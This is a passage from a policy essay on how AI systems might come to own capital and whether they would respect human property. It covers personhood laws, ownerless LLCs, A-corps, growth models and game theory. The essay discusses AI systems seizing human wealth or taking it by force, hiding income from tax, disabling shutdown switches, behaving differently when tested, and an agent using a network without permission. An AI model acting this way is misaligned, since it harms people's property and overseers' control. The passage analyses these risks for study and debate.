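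AI could make that work faster. Breeden suggests that supervisors might use agents to combine many kinds of data, and perhaps build a "digital twin" of the financial system to simulate how its participants would react to a shock. Supervisors could also test an AI trader in ways they can't test a person. They could put the same system through a thousand simulated markets, change one rival's price each time, and see whether it punishes the rival for competing. Calvano and his co-authors exposed collusion this way. But some models behave differently when tested, as Breeden notes. A supervisor would also need access to the exact system a firm was using.

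People have already lost the ability to judge trades as they happen in the fastest markets, and AI agents could extend that loss to slower decisions, such as which companies to fund. Officials who once halted trading themselves now set the thresholds at which software does it, but they can still ban a firm, make it pay compensation or forbid a type of agent. Owners need more than orderly trading, though, because AI investors could take an extra 1% a year from the people whose money they manage without disrupting the market or triggering a circuit breaker, and this could continue for decades.

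## How AI systems could come to own capital

No US state lets an AI system own property. If an AI investor takes an extra 1% a year from its clients, that money legally belongs to the company or person that runs the system, and the human share of capital stays the same. For that share to fall, AI systems would have to hold wealth themselves. They could become legal persons, run companies that nobody owns, control digital money directly, or manage property whose owners never check on it.

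### Legal personhood

In law, a person is anything that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Humans are natural persons, while companies are juristic persons, which have some of the same powers because this makes business easier. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the distinction to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, which explained how a monastery could hold rights even though it had no soul.

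Legislators could grant AI systems legal personhood. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for robots in 2017, but the EU never adopted it. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that an AI system cannot be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because an author must be able to own property.

Several US states have ruled out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, these laws stop government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person. Tennessee is probably the fourth state with such a law. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill in April. The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in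 June, but Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four states with such laws in November. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2.

Some proposals go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. It would also deny them legal rights as spouses, managers and property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a planned bill in Kentucky would stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

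Denying AI systems legal personhood blocks only the most direct way for them to own capital. A state that does this still treats a company as a legal person, even if software makes all the company's decisions. States also generally recognise companies from other states, so if one state allowed companies run entirely by AI, that might be enough to let them own capital in others.

### Companies with no people in them

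The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing US law may let software control property through a company. A limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person, and its founders can write almost any rules into its operating agreement. One founder could put money into an LLC, write an agreement that requires it to do whatever a program decides, and then resign as its only member. The company would then have no owners, because an LLC's members are its owners, and the program would control its money. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argues that a careful founder could avoid this. In another version, two companies own each other.

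Other lawyers doubt that judges would accept such a company, and no court is known to have upheld one. It would also need a human donor to start it. But if it survived, it would reduce the human share of capital under today's law, because nobody would own it, even indirectly.

Trusts are a less promising way for AI systems to own capital. Some states allow trusts that have no human beneficiary and instead serve a purpose, such as looking after a collection of paintings. But a trustee must be legally able to hold property, so software cannot serve as one. At most, the trust's terms could require a human or bank trustee to follow a program's investment choices.

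Delaware, where most large US companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. In July 2026 it proposed a new kind of company for AI agents, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), an AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued within a supervised trial. Hoel and Aguirre describe it as similar to a single-member LLC run entirely by an AI agent. If so, an AIC would still have an owner, who could presumably take its profits.

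The plan has met resistance. On 26 October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). It was still a proposal in mid-November, when Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, noted unanswered questions about its transparency.

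Apart from any concern for AI rights, human owners might set up AI-run companies to limit their own losses when an AI causes harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents an analysis in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank asks who pays for such harm. Suppose someone has $1 million in a business whose AI agents might cause a $1 million accident. If she keeps the money in one company, she could lose it all. If she splits it among 100 companies with $10,000 each, an accident at one of them costs her at most $10,000, unless a court makes her or the other companies pay the rest. Hiring human managers for 100 companies would be expensive, but AI entities cost almost nothing to create. If they all use the same model, though, a single defect could make them all cause harm at once.

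### Digital wallets and absent owners

An AI agent can control cryptocurrency without any legal status. Whoever knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in it, and the network does not check whether a person entered the key. If an agent generated a key and never revealed it, nobody else could move the money.

The law would still not treat the agent as the owner. A court might decide that the money belonged to whoever had deployed the agent, but the court could not transfer bitcoin without the key. It would have more power over digital dollars such as USDC and Tether, which their issuers can freeze. The agent would also need to pay for computing, and a cloud provider that knew its customer was a runaway program could shut it down.

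People have already given money to a chatbot. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the artist Andy Ayrey. Strangers then sent it tokens because it promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and its holdings were soon worth more than $1 million. But Ayrey looked after the money, so Truth Terminal was not really an independent investor.

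The easiest route is for an owner to let an AI agent manage an account, as Robinhood's customers already do, and never look at it again. This requires no new law and no secret keys. She remains the legal owner, so the share of capital that humans own does not fall, but the agent makes every decision about the account.

In the US, a bank or broker that hears nothing from a customer for a set period, typically three to five years, has to hand the account to the state, which holds it for the owner or her heirs. An AI agent that logged in and traded every day might make an abandoned account look active. When an owner dies, the property passes to her heirs, or to the state if she has none. Neither rule lets the agent keep the property. An agent could keep control more easily by finding a living owner who didn't question its decisions.

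### The A-corp proposal

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that AI systems run but people must own. Their main reason is that AI agents are hard to hold responsible.

In one example, a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because one of the agents involved used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network.

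An A-corp would connect every economically significant action by an AI agent to a registered company with publicly named human owners. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. The owners would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which could issue more limited keys to other agents. One agent might be able to read network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require AI agents to show such credentials for any of these actions, and businesses to check them.

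The company's property is meant to make the AI systems behave. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it has a reason to avoid fines and to keep the keys away from agents that might waste the company's assets. A-corps that chose their agents badly would run out of money and disappear. The systems only need to act in ways that further their goals; they don't need to be conscious or fear punishment.

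Arbel and colleagues recommend limited liability for A-corp owners, who would normally lose no more than they invested. They expect registration and capital costs to discourage people from creating huge numbers of A-corps. Zucca thinks that minimum capital requirements become ineffective when owners can split a business cheaply.

One objection to A-corps is that successful ones would accumulate wealth and speed up human disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the returns from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people, and such taxes might do less harm than taxes on human work, since an AI system may not want leisure. Voters could also ban AI systems from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had proved trustworthy.

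A-corps address the worry about ownership better than the worry about control. People would own every A-corp, so the human share of ownership would formally remain 100%. But the human owner would have given an AI system the main key, which would let it spend all of the company's assets.

The proposal also has trouble satisfying both the owner and the AI manager. A manager has a reason to protect the company's money only if it expects to use some of it for its own goals. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take everything as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AI systems a "salary", meaning permission to spend part of the assets as the systems wish. The better these incentives worked, the more of the benefit would go to AI systems, even though people would still own all the shares.

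### Whether competition favours AI owners

Davidson doubts that AI systems would get to keep much of what they earn, partly because he thinks competition does not force owners to give up those earnings. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he also argues that if AI systems did earn wages, copying the systems would push those wages down to running costs. If the wages stayed higher, he argues, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

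The argument about competition holds if AI systems perform equally well without a reward. Suppose a system earns its owner $100 if it gets no reward and $120 if it can keep a tenth for its own purposes. An owner who lets it keep the tenth ends up with $108, and one who doesn't ends up with $100, so competition would favour giving the reward. If every owner gave up a tenth of new wealth, the human share would halve in about 26 years at 30% annual growth. An owner could avoid this by using an equally capable system that needs no reward. Davidson also mentions that people might give AI systems property out of sympathy, which competition would neither require nor prevent.

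He is more concerned about companies with no human owner. If AI systems trained to make money could own property, earn profits and lobby governments, he would want a person to own the company unless there was strong evidence that the systems were deeply aligned.

Whether AI systems could build up capital from wages depends on how easy it is to make more copies of them. Suppose an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run and does work worth $50 an hour. While there are few such workers, each could charge nearly $50 an hour and save nearly $49. But anyone who can rent a computer can start another copy, and people will keep doing so until the wage falls close to $1. The workers then spend almost everything they earn on computing and have little left to invest.

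A commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, because competition would push their revenue down to their costs. Yet some companies do earn more than their costs, reinvest the profit, and gain a lasting advantage from their size or their networks of customers. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably stay slightly above running costs.

Even small savings from wages could eventually give AI systems a large share of capital. If AI systems saved $1 of wages for every $20 that owners of capital reinvested, about 5% of new wealth would go to AI systems. With equal returns and no other differences in saving, the human share of wealth would take nearly 500 years to halve at 3% growth, but only about 55 years at 30%. Limits on the number of AI systems could speed up this decline by keeping their labour scarce and their wages high.

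Taxes could stop the human share of wealth from falling if governments managed to collect them. Suppose everyone earns 8% a year on their wealth, AI systems reinvest everything, and people spend 3% of their wealth each year. AI systems' wealth then grows by 8% a year and people's by 5%. A 50% tax on the AI systems' income cuts their growth to 4%, so the human share rises, even if people immediately spend all the tax revenue. But if AI systems hide half their income, their wealth grows by 6% and the human share falls again.

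AI systems might not find it difficult to avoid tax. The same commenter compared taxing machines to taxing corporations, which can already shift profits around. A group of AI systems could blur the line between consumption and investment even more easily. For example, a system that ran extra copies of itself because it wanted to exist more could record the cost as a business expense. Davidson agreed that this might let AI systems turn the economy towards their own preferences while avoiding tax.

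Mowshowitz finds it funny that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts as a growing source of capital but not AI systems. He thinks people must choose between AI systems that can't own property, and so can't do business properly, and AI systems that own property and outgrow humans. The A-corp weakens the claim that AI systems need to own property to do business properly. A company's purchasing manager can spend millions without owning any of the money, and an AI agent could do the same with a limited key.

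His second point is stronger, but it assumes that AI systems already have some money. He says the best returns will go to AI systems that someone has instructed, directly or indirectly, to seek them. If a human owner gave the instruction, the returns belong to her. AI systems that start with no capital cannot overtake human owners, however well they invest. They would first have to get capital from gifts, theft, ownerless companies or wages earned before copies became common. After that, slightly faster growth would eventually put them ahead.

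### Two economies side by side

The economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka describe what might happen next in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, the economy makes its output, Y, from physical capital, K, and thinking, S. Capital includes computers and robots. Both people (H) and AI systems (A) supply thinking. One version of the model is

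Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω]^(1/ω)

where α and β are weights between 0 and 1. The exponent θ is negative, which makes capital and thinking complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other. While AI is only a tool for people, ω is negative too. Once AI can do every essential task, ω is positive, and production can continue without human thinking.

Suppose α is 0.5, θ is −1, and K and S are both 100. Output is then 100, and capital receives half of it. If AI raises S to 10,000 while K stays at 100, output rises only to 198, and capital receives 99% of it. In the long run, the income shares of human work and AI software both tend to zero, because machines are the scarce input.

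This supports Davidson's view that AI systems won't get rich from wages. If people own the computers and robots, they receive nearly all the income. But the economists think AI's share of income could rise sharply for a time, before hardware becomes the bottleneck. AI systems that kept their earnings during that period could buy their own hardware.

In the economists' "dual economy", AI systems keep what they earn, either because their managers allow it to compete or because the systems take it by force. They might hold it as legal persons, through human "puppets", or illegally. The economists assume that AI systems nevertheless respect people's ownership of physical capital. People and AI systems both accumulate capital, and the economists expect the fraction owned by AI systems, ζ, to approach 1.

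They argue that the AI part of the economy can grow faster because it can multiply both its minds and its machines, while the human part relies on human thinking, perhaps with AI as a tool, and the supply of human thinking grows slowly. If the human part grew by 3% a year and the AI part by 30%, the human share of the economy would fall from 99% to half in about 20 years and to 1% in about 39. By then, people would be more than three times as rich as at the start, and inequality among them might have fallen.

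However, the economists deliberately leave saving and markets unspecified, so the fall in the human share depends on people keeping their capital in the slow part of the economy, not just on the production function. Someone who owned a thousand robots could rent them to the AI part and earn what AI owners earn. If everyone did this, the human share would fall only because people spend more of their wealth than AI systems do, and the fall could take a century or more. People would fall behind much faster if AI systems refused to deal with them, cheated them, or kept the best investments for themselves.

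### Whether a falling human share would be a loss

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argues that it need not be bad for people to lose most of their relative wealth and power. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which AI systems come to hold most of the wealth and make most of the decisions without stealing people's property, impoverishing them or taking away their legal rights. In the peaceful case, he argues, people could live much better than they do today, just as many landowners came to live better when industry overtook farming.

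Barnett argues that it should not matter morally whether a mind runs on neurons or computer chips. Parents accept that their children will grow up, become independent and perhaps gain power over them, and he sees no reason to treat a sufficiently sophisticated AI system differently. He asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite its preferences whenever it wants something else. Most people would be horrified, yet he thinks much of AI safety research aims for the same relationship with AI systems.

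One reply is that the AI systems' activities might contain nothing that people value. In the scenario Davidson wrote to test his own view, people gradually accept AI systems that use most of the world's resources for their own ends. If an AI system wants to make paperclips, they say, "who am I to judge?" They might have little selfish reason to object, because they would still be alive and comfortable. But the resources of space, which could have supported enormous numbers of happy lives, would go to something worthless by human standards.

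Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have complex preferences and probably experiences too, since consciousness seems to be common among animals and may come with the abilities that any capable agent needs. He also leans towards the view that satisfying preferences matters whatever kind of mind has them. Hoel and Aguirre disagree, arguing that the design of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even if today's systems were conscious, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because they work in swarms and do not form lasting individuals.

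Neither side can settle this yet, and the answer may differ between AI systems. But Barnett's case requires both that AI systems can live well and that the ones that can end up with the wealth. Owners who save the most get richer fastest, so an AI system that spent half its income on music, friendship or mathematics for its own sake would grow more slowly than one that bought more computers. Competition could therefore leave most of the world's capital with the owners least likely to use it for anything worthwhile, even if many other AI systems had rich inner lives.

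The Regulatory Review criticises the state laws for permanently settling a question while research is still producing new evidence on it, and notes that Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". Barnett accepts that governments should extend freedoms to AI systems gradually, because nobody has much experience of how the systems would use them. A legislature can repeal a ban on AI ownership within months if the evidence changes, but taking property back from AI owners who already held most of the world's wealth would be much harder. If Barnett is right about AI minds, however, delaying ownership would be unjust to every system that had to work without pay in the meantime.

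## Whether property rights would still protect human owners

Human owners who invest well, save enough and check their agents carefully could still lose out to AI systems, because a title to an asset is valuable only to the extent that others uphold it.

### A claim that others have to uphold

Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, describes property as a relation between an owner, a thing and everyone else, in which the owner's authority over the thing is secure against other people's claims. A farmer can at least guard his land with a shotgun, but a shareholder owns an entry in a register, and she gets her dividends because clerks, judges and ultimately the police act on that entry.

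People usually respect each other's property without police involvement because each expects the others to do the same, much as they drive on the same side of the road. When somebody refuses, the outcome depends on who can use force. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws did not apply on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it, and in 1838 soldiers drove the Cherokee west.

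Governments have practical reasons to protect their citizens' property, because citizens pay taxes, staff offices, and serve in the army and police, where they can refuse orders. Under full automation, a government could raise its revenue from machines and use them as soldiers. Property rights would then depend on whether the AI systems that ran the courts and guarded buildings enforced them. Systems aligned with the law would protect owners whether or not the government needed those owners. People disagree about what would happen if the systems were not aligned with the law.

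### Why AI systems might ignore human titles

Mowshowitz collected several sceptical reactions to Trammell and Patel's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for decades, compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that property has not survived changes of this size in the past. The historical record is more mixed. Russian landowners lost their land after 1917, but the Grosvenors kept their London estate through the Industrial Revolution. New rulers have threatened owners more than new technology has, but superhuman AI is a technology that could also take power.

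In Kulveit's mocking account, people first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable, then fall back on saying the same of their shares in AI companies. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, he complains that economists let the numbers in their models change but assume that society keeps its basic structure. He expects people to lose their share of capital, then their share of the capacity for violence. Their threats would stop working, and they would then lose control of the state.

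In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson questions Trammell and Patel's combination of assumptions. He doubts that AI could become so capable and still be under human control and the property law of 2025, and thinks it more realistic that people would lose control. He also expects that if AI did bring abundance, people's understanding of property would change considerably. Owners could therefore lose their claims because other people changed the rules, even if every AI system obeyed the law. Thompson offers both points as intuitions and does not say how the change would happen.

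Mowshowitz expects that AI systems would agree to seize what people own if people were not already losing their wealth fast enough. The systems could still respect each other's property, so they would not have to abolish property itself, which they might find useful. He says such seizures have often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems would protect people's property out of self-interest if they had property of their own. Assadi works at Mechanize, the start-up Barnett co-founded. His main example is Alaska, which contains about $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would worry about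 being next, and would stop working and investing.

He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Confiscation was not the only cause, because there was also a civil war. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the country needed, and idle human shareholders would do no such work.

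In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the podcaster Daniel Filan objected that if AI systems do all the work, they could draw an obvious line between those who contribute and those who don't. Assadi replied that each generation of AI will become obsolete, so a system that helps to rob useless humans has accepted a rule that will one day apply to itself. He added that even the best systems, which might never become obsolete, could worry that the weaker ones they employ would strike or demand higher pay.

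Weaker AI systems might work less if people's property were seized. This would discourage seizure, but less so the more people own. Suppose all wealth is worth ten years of output and people own 5% of it. Seizing their share brings a one-time gain of half a year's output. If weaker AI systems do 40% of the work and respond by working a tenth less, annual output falls by 4%, and the losses exceed the gain after about 12 years. If people own half of all wealth, that takes 125 years, and few investors would give up the gain to avoid losses that far off.

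Assadi's argument holds only if there are many AI systems, none can win alone, and no sudden leap puts one far ahead. He considers three arrangements that AI systems might prefer to the present one.

A single superintelligent system could keep all property for itself. It would have no one to trade with and no one to fear, so the precedent set by taking human property would not matter. Around the start of 2026, Assadi gave a 5 to 10% chance to the kind of leap that could produce such a system, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that past software research paid off well enough to sustain that acceleration. But that research also had growing supplies of chips and data, whereas in a sudden leap the number of chips would be fixed and AI systems would have to produce all their own data. He calls the evidence behind his estimate extremely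 noisy.

Another possibility is that only systems that are superhumanly good at coordinating would have property. If they could act as one, they would not need a convention to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi replies that even rational parties fail to agree when they cannot verify each other's strength or bind their future selves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He adds that organisations of very different sophistication already coexist. Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although the man could never understand how Amazon works. But this comparison leaves out the police, whom Amazon does not control, and the man would be less safe if it did.

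Finally, AI systems could reserve property for themselves. Assadi sees no reason why the world should divide into humans and AI systems instead of into mixed coalitions of both. He thinks that denying AI systems any rights would make that division far more obvious, and notes that slave revolts often led to massacres of free people.

Filan's best objection is that people can tell that pigs do not want to die and eat them anyway, without worrying about the example this sets for more powerful beings. Assadi answered that most people have never imagined such beings, while every AI system will know that better ones are coming.

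### When seizing wealth frightens nobody else

English history challenges Assadi's argument more than Alaska does. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses and took their estates. The monks had great wealth and ancient titles but no army, and a revolt in the north failed to save them, though most received pensions. Other landowners kept investing. Many bought the seized land from the Crown and then had good reason to defend their new titles. The economists Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer have found that the places most affected later had higher farm yields and more industry. The monks were easy to tell apart from other landowners, so the buyers had little reason to think they would be next.

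Seizures also happen even when they frighten others. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent. It took everything they owned and used the money to find more victims. Foreigners became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant because they could not collect debts from those the Inquisition had imprisoned. The Inquisition profited at Portugal's expense, and the king could do little to stop it. An AI system might likewise seize human wealth if it kept the proceeds while the rest of the economy bore most of the cost.

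Other weak groups have kept their property for a long time when they were useful to those who could have taken it. Some Indian royal houses held on to their lands until 1948, as Assadi notes, although the British could have taken them by force. The princes helped the British to govern cheaply. Immigrants and foreign companies own property in many countries where they cannot vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments seldom tax these owners so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the governments would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

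### Turning a conflict into repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein, two of the three people who proposed A-corps, base their defence on that usefulness. Under present law, an AI company may delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system therefore has a reason to attack first, and people have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between people and AI systems. Each cell of the table lists people's payoff first and the AI systems' payoff second.

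| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 5,000 is more than 3,000 and 1,000 is more than nothing. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

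A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Small contracts could still discourage an attack by making continued trade worth more. Suppose AI systems can own property, make contracts and sue, and that each trade, such as exchanging computing power for a new vaccine, is worth 3 to each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

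This makes peace possible but not certain. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does best by attacking. When a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, a player should choose trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will too, but about 17% is enough when trade is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights early, to signal that humans intend to trade.

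The model understates how attractive attacking would be. A player who attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. A real attacker would keep its past profits, so only future trade would give it a reason to hold back. Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, and suggest that including it would just require more rounds. But if each trade is worth a fraction r less than the one before, all future trades together are worth only 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. That allows a discount rate of about 20% a year if players trade daily, but if they trade once a year, they must be patient enough to discount the future by less than 0.06% a year.

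The payoffs are illustrative, but the same condition applies to real sums. If an AI system discounts the future by 5% a year and could safely seize $100 trillion, it would need to expect more than $5 trillion a year from trading with people to gain more by trading than by seizing.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once people have nothing to offer. People could sell their land and other resources, but only once. AI systems might still buy human labor even if they did every job better. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could complete her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half-hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people do not run on chips. If it were short of energy, it would do better to take the energy that keeps people alive. *On comparative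 advantage and AGI* also points out that comparative advantage does not ensure that wages stay above what people need to live.

Their reasoning about another kind of right suggests that property rights would protect idle owners poorly. They doubt that a law against deleting AI systems would be enough, because it would help AI systems only at people's expense, and people would be tempted to break it. A dividend paid to a shareholder who no longer contributes anything has the same weakness, because the machines would run just as well without her, even if her savings bought them.

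There is some evidence that economic ties make people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial also gives Assadi some support, because its participants gained a financial stake without having to work for the other side. But none of these groups could have seized everything the other owned with little loss to itself.

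Either defence could fail while the other still holds. Assadi's requires many AI systems but does not depend on people being useful. Salib and Goldstein's could work with a single AI system, but only while that system gains from trading with people.

### The power to destroy

People who produce nothing might still be able to do serious damage to anyone who tried to take their property. Assadi points to insurgencies, in which weak groups often do great damage to strong ones. Filan adds that people could destroy more as the AI systems' property becomes more valuable, unless the systems' security improves too.

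In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI systems instead had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% from a war, so people could safely own up to 24%. If the AI systems had a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 5%, people could safely own about 6%.

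By this arithmetic, people are in most danger while they own far more than they can defend, as Mowshowitz argues of rich but powerless groups. If AI systems slowly gained wealth through saving and trade, they would have steadily less to gain from a war. Giving them property rights, as Assadi wants, could therefore make people safer, partly by reducing the share of wealth that humans own.

People could also try to make a war more destructive for AI systems than for themselves. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems attacked. People would lose less than AI systems would, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. But such a threat gives AI systems a reason to disarm people first, especially if they expect people to build more such weapons. Assadi is "not at all optimistic" about what would happen to people who regularly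 attacked AI systems.

### Depending on the state

People who lost their wages would live on government payments or on income from capital, which they would need courts to protect. Kulveit and his co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people would come to rely more on the state just as the state came to need them less. The US federal government, for example, now gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. People living on dividends or public payments would also be unable to strike, as workers can, if they felt cheated. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that those in power would have less incentive to care about people.

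When India's princes gave up their territories after independence, the government promised them yearly payments and wrote the promise into the constitution. Parliament amended the constitution and abolished the payments in 1971. By then the princes had little left to bargain with and were too few to decide an election.

Human owners would be far more numerous, and their votes could protect them as long as the AI systems running the government obeyed the results. Their safety would then depend more on alignment than on their own strength. Filan suggested that if people could reliably align AI systems, giving those systems property rights would add little to human safety. Assadi largely agreed, but he expects later generations of AI to drift from the values of the first. He wants the systems to depend on a shared set of property rules before that happens.

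### What each side would have to show

Assadi would have to show that AI systems see robbing people as a threat to themselves. Researchers could test part of this now by putting AI agents in a simulated economy where one group owns a lot and contributes nothing, and letting the others vote on whether to take its property. If the agents voted against taking the property more often when they expected to become obsolete themselves, that would support his claim. The result might not hold for much more capable systems with real wealth at stake.

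Salib and Goldstein would need to identify something that people could still sell to AI systems under full automation, and show that it would be worth more than the property AI systems could seize. So far they have shown only that such trade is possible.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the sea assumes that AI systems would be indifferent both to human law and to what other AI systems might do. He would have to show that training is likely to produce such systems, or that one system could overpower all the rest. Mowshowitz's argument works only if rival AI systems can agree on who inherits human property, divide the proceeds, and trust each other afterwards. Henry VIII could settle those questions himself because he was king, but AI systems with no ruler might fight over the property before they had taken all of it.

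## Policies to keep people as owners and decision-makers

While people still run governments, they can act before knowing whether AI systems would respect human property. They can spread capital more widely, tax the wealth that AI systems accumulate, and limit what AI agents may decide or own. These policies address different problems. A law that requires AI advisers to act in their clients' interests doesn't help someone without savings, and giving people free shares does little good if the AI system that manages them keeps the gains.

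### Giving people capital

The best-known proposal for replacing lost wages is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI profits could fund payments worth 11% of GDP once AI was five to six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appeared. In the United States that would be about $10,000 per person a year. But the payments would not give recipients any capital, and recipients would depend on the government to keep paying.

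*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the alternatives by how much control over capital they give citizens. With a public wealth fund, the state owns shares and either pays out the dividends or spends them on public services. The state can vote the shares and keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each person income-producing assets of their own, so the dividends and votes do not pass through the state.

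Alaska shows why it matters whether people own capital directly or through the state. Its oil-funded wealth fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the dividend money, which cut the payment to $1,022 per person, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The fund was in good health, but residents owned it only through the state, which could keep the money.

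Individual ownership can fail too. In 1992 Russia gave nearly all of its 148 million people a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs immediately for cash or put them into funds that collapsed. Within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, partly through rigged auctions held later. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore recommends barring people from selling their grants or accumulating other people's.

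Davidson has sketched a scheme with a similar safeguard, in which the state gives people money that they must invest and lets them draw only the yearly return. The US government is trying something similar on a tiny scale. It puts $1,000 into an index fund for each child born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents sign up, and the child cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. At 7% a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by then.

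People who spend only the return on their capital keep the capital, but their share of the economy can still shrink. Suppose everyone receives $100,000 of capital. In one economy, capital earns 5% a year, and owners reinvest enough for total capital to grow by 3%. In another, it earns 30% and total capital grows by 25%.

| | 5% return, 3% growth | 30% return, 25% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income if she draws the whole return | $5,000, permanently | $30,000, permanently |
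| Part of her original share of all capital left after 20 years | 55% | 1.2% |
| First-year income if she draws only enough to keep her share constant | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| The same income after 20 years | $3,600 | $434,000 |

At the higher return, the cautious rule pays more after about eight years. A scheme meant to keep people as owners should therefore require them to reinvest part of the return, and a larger share when the economy grows faster. This would also narrow the spending gap between people and AI owners, which the grants alone would not do if other people funded them.

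Grants of this size would cost the United States about $34 trillion, roughly a fifth of all household wealth. A government could build them up slowly, or require large companies to give some of their shares to a public fund. One proposal bases each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so companies would gain little by moving their headquarters abroad.

Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen a "kill switch" for some of the machines they own. Workers can strike if a government ignores them, and citizens could similarly switch off their robots. They acknowledge the immense risk of accidents, and AI systems that tried to avoid being shut down would have a reason to disable the switches first. Ordinary cash payments may also be safer than this argument assumes. Every developed country already supports large numbers of people who produce little, especially the old, though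 it still depends on the work and taxes of everyone else.

### Comparing grants with taxes

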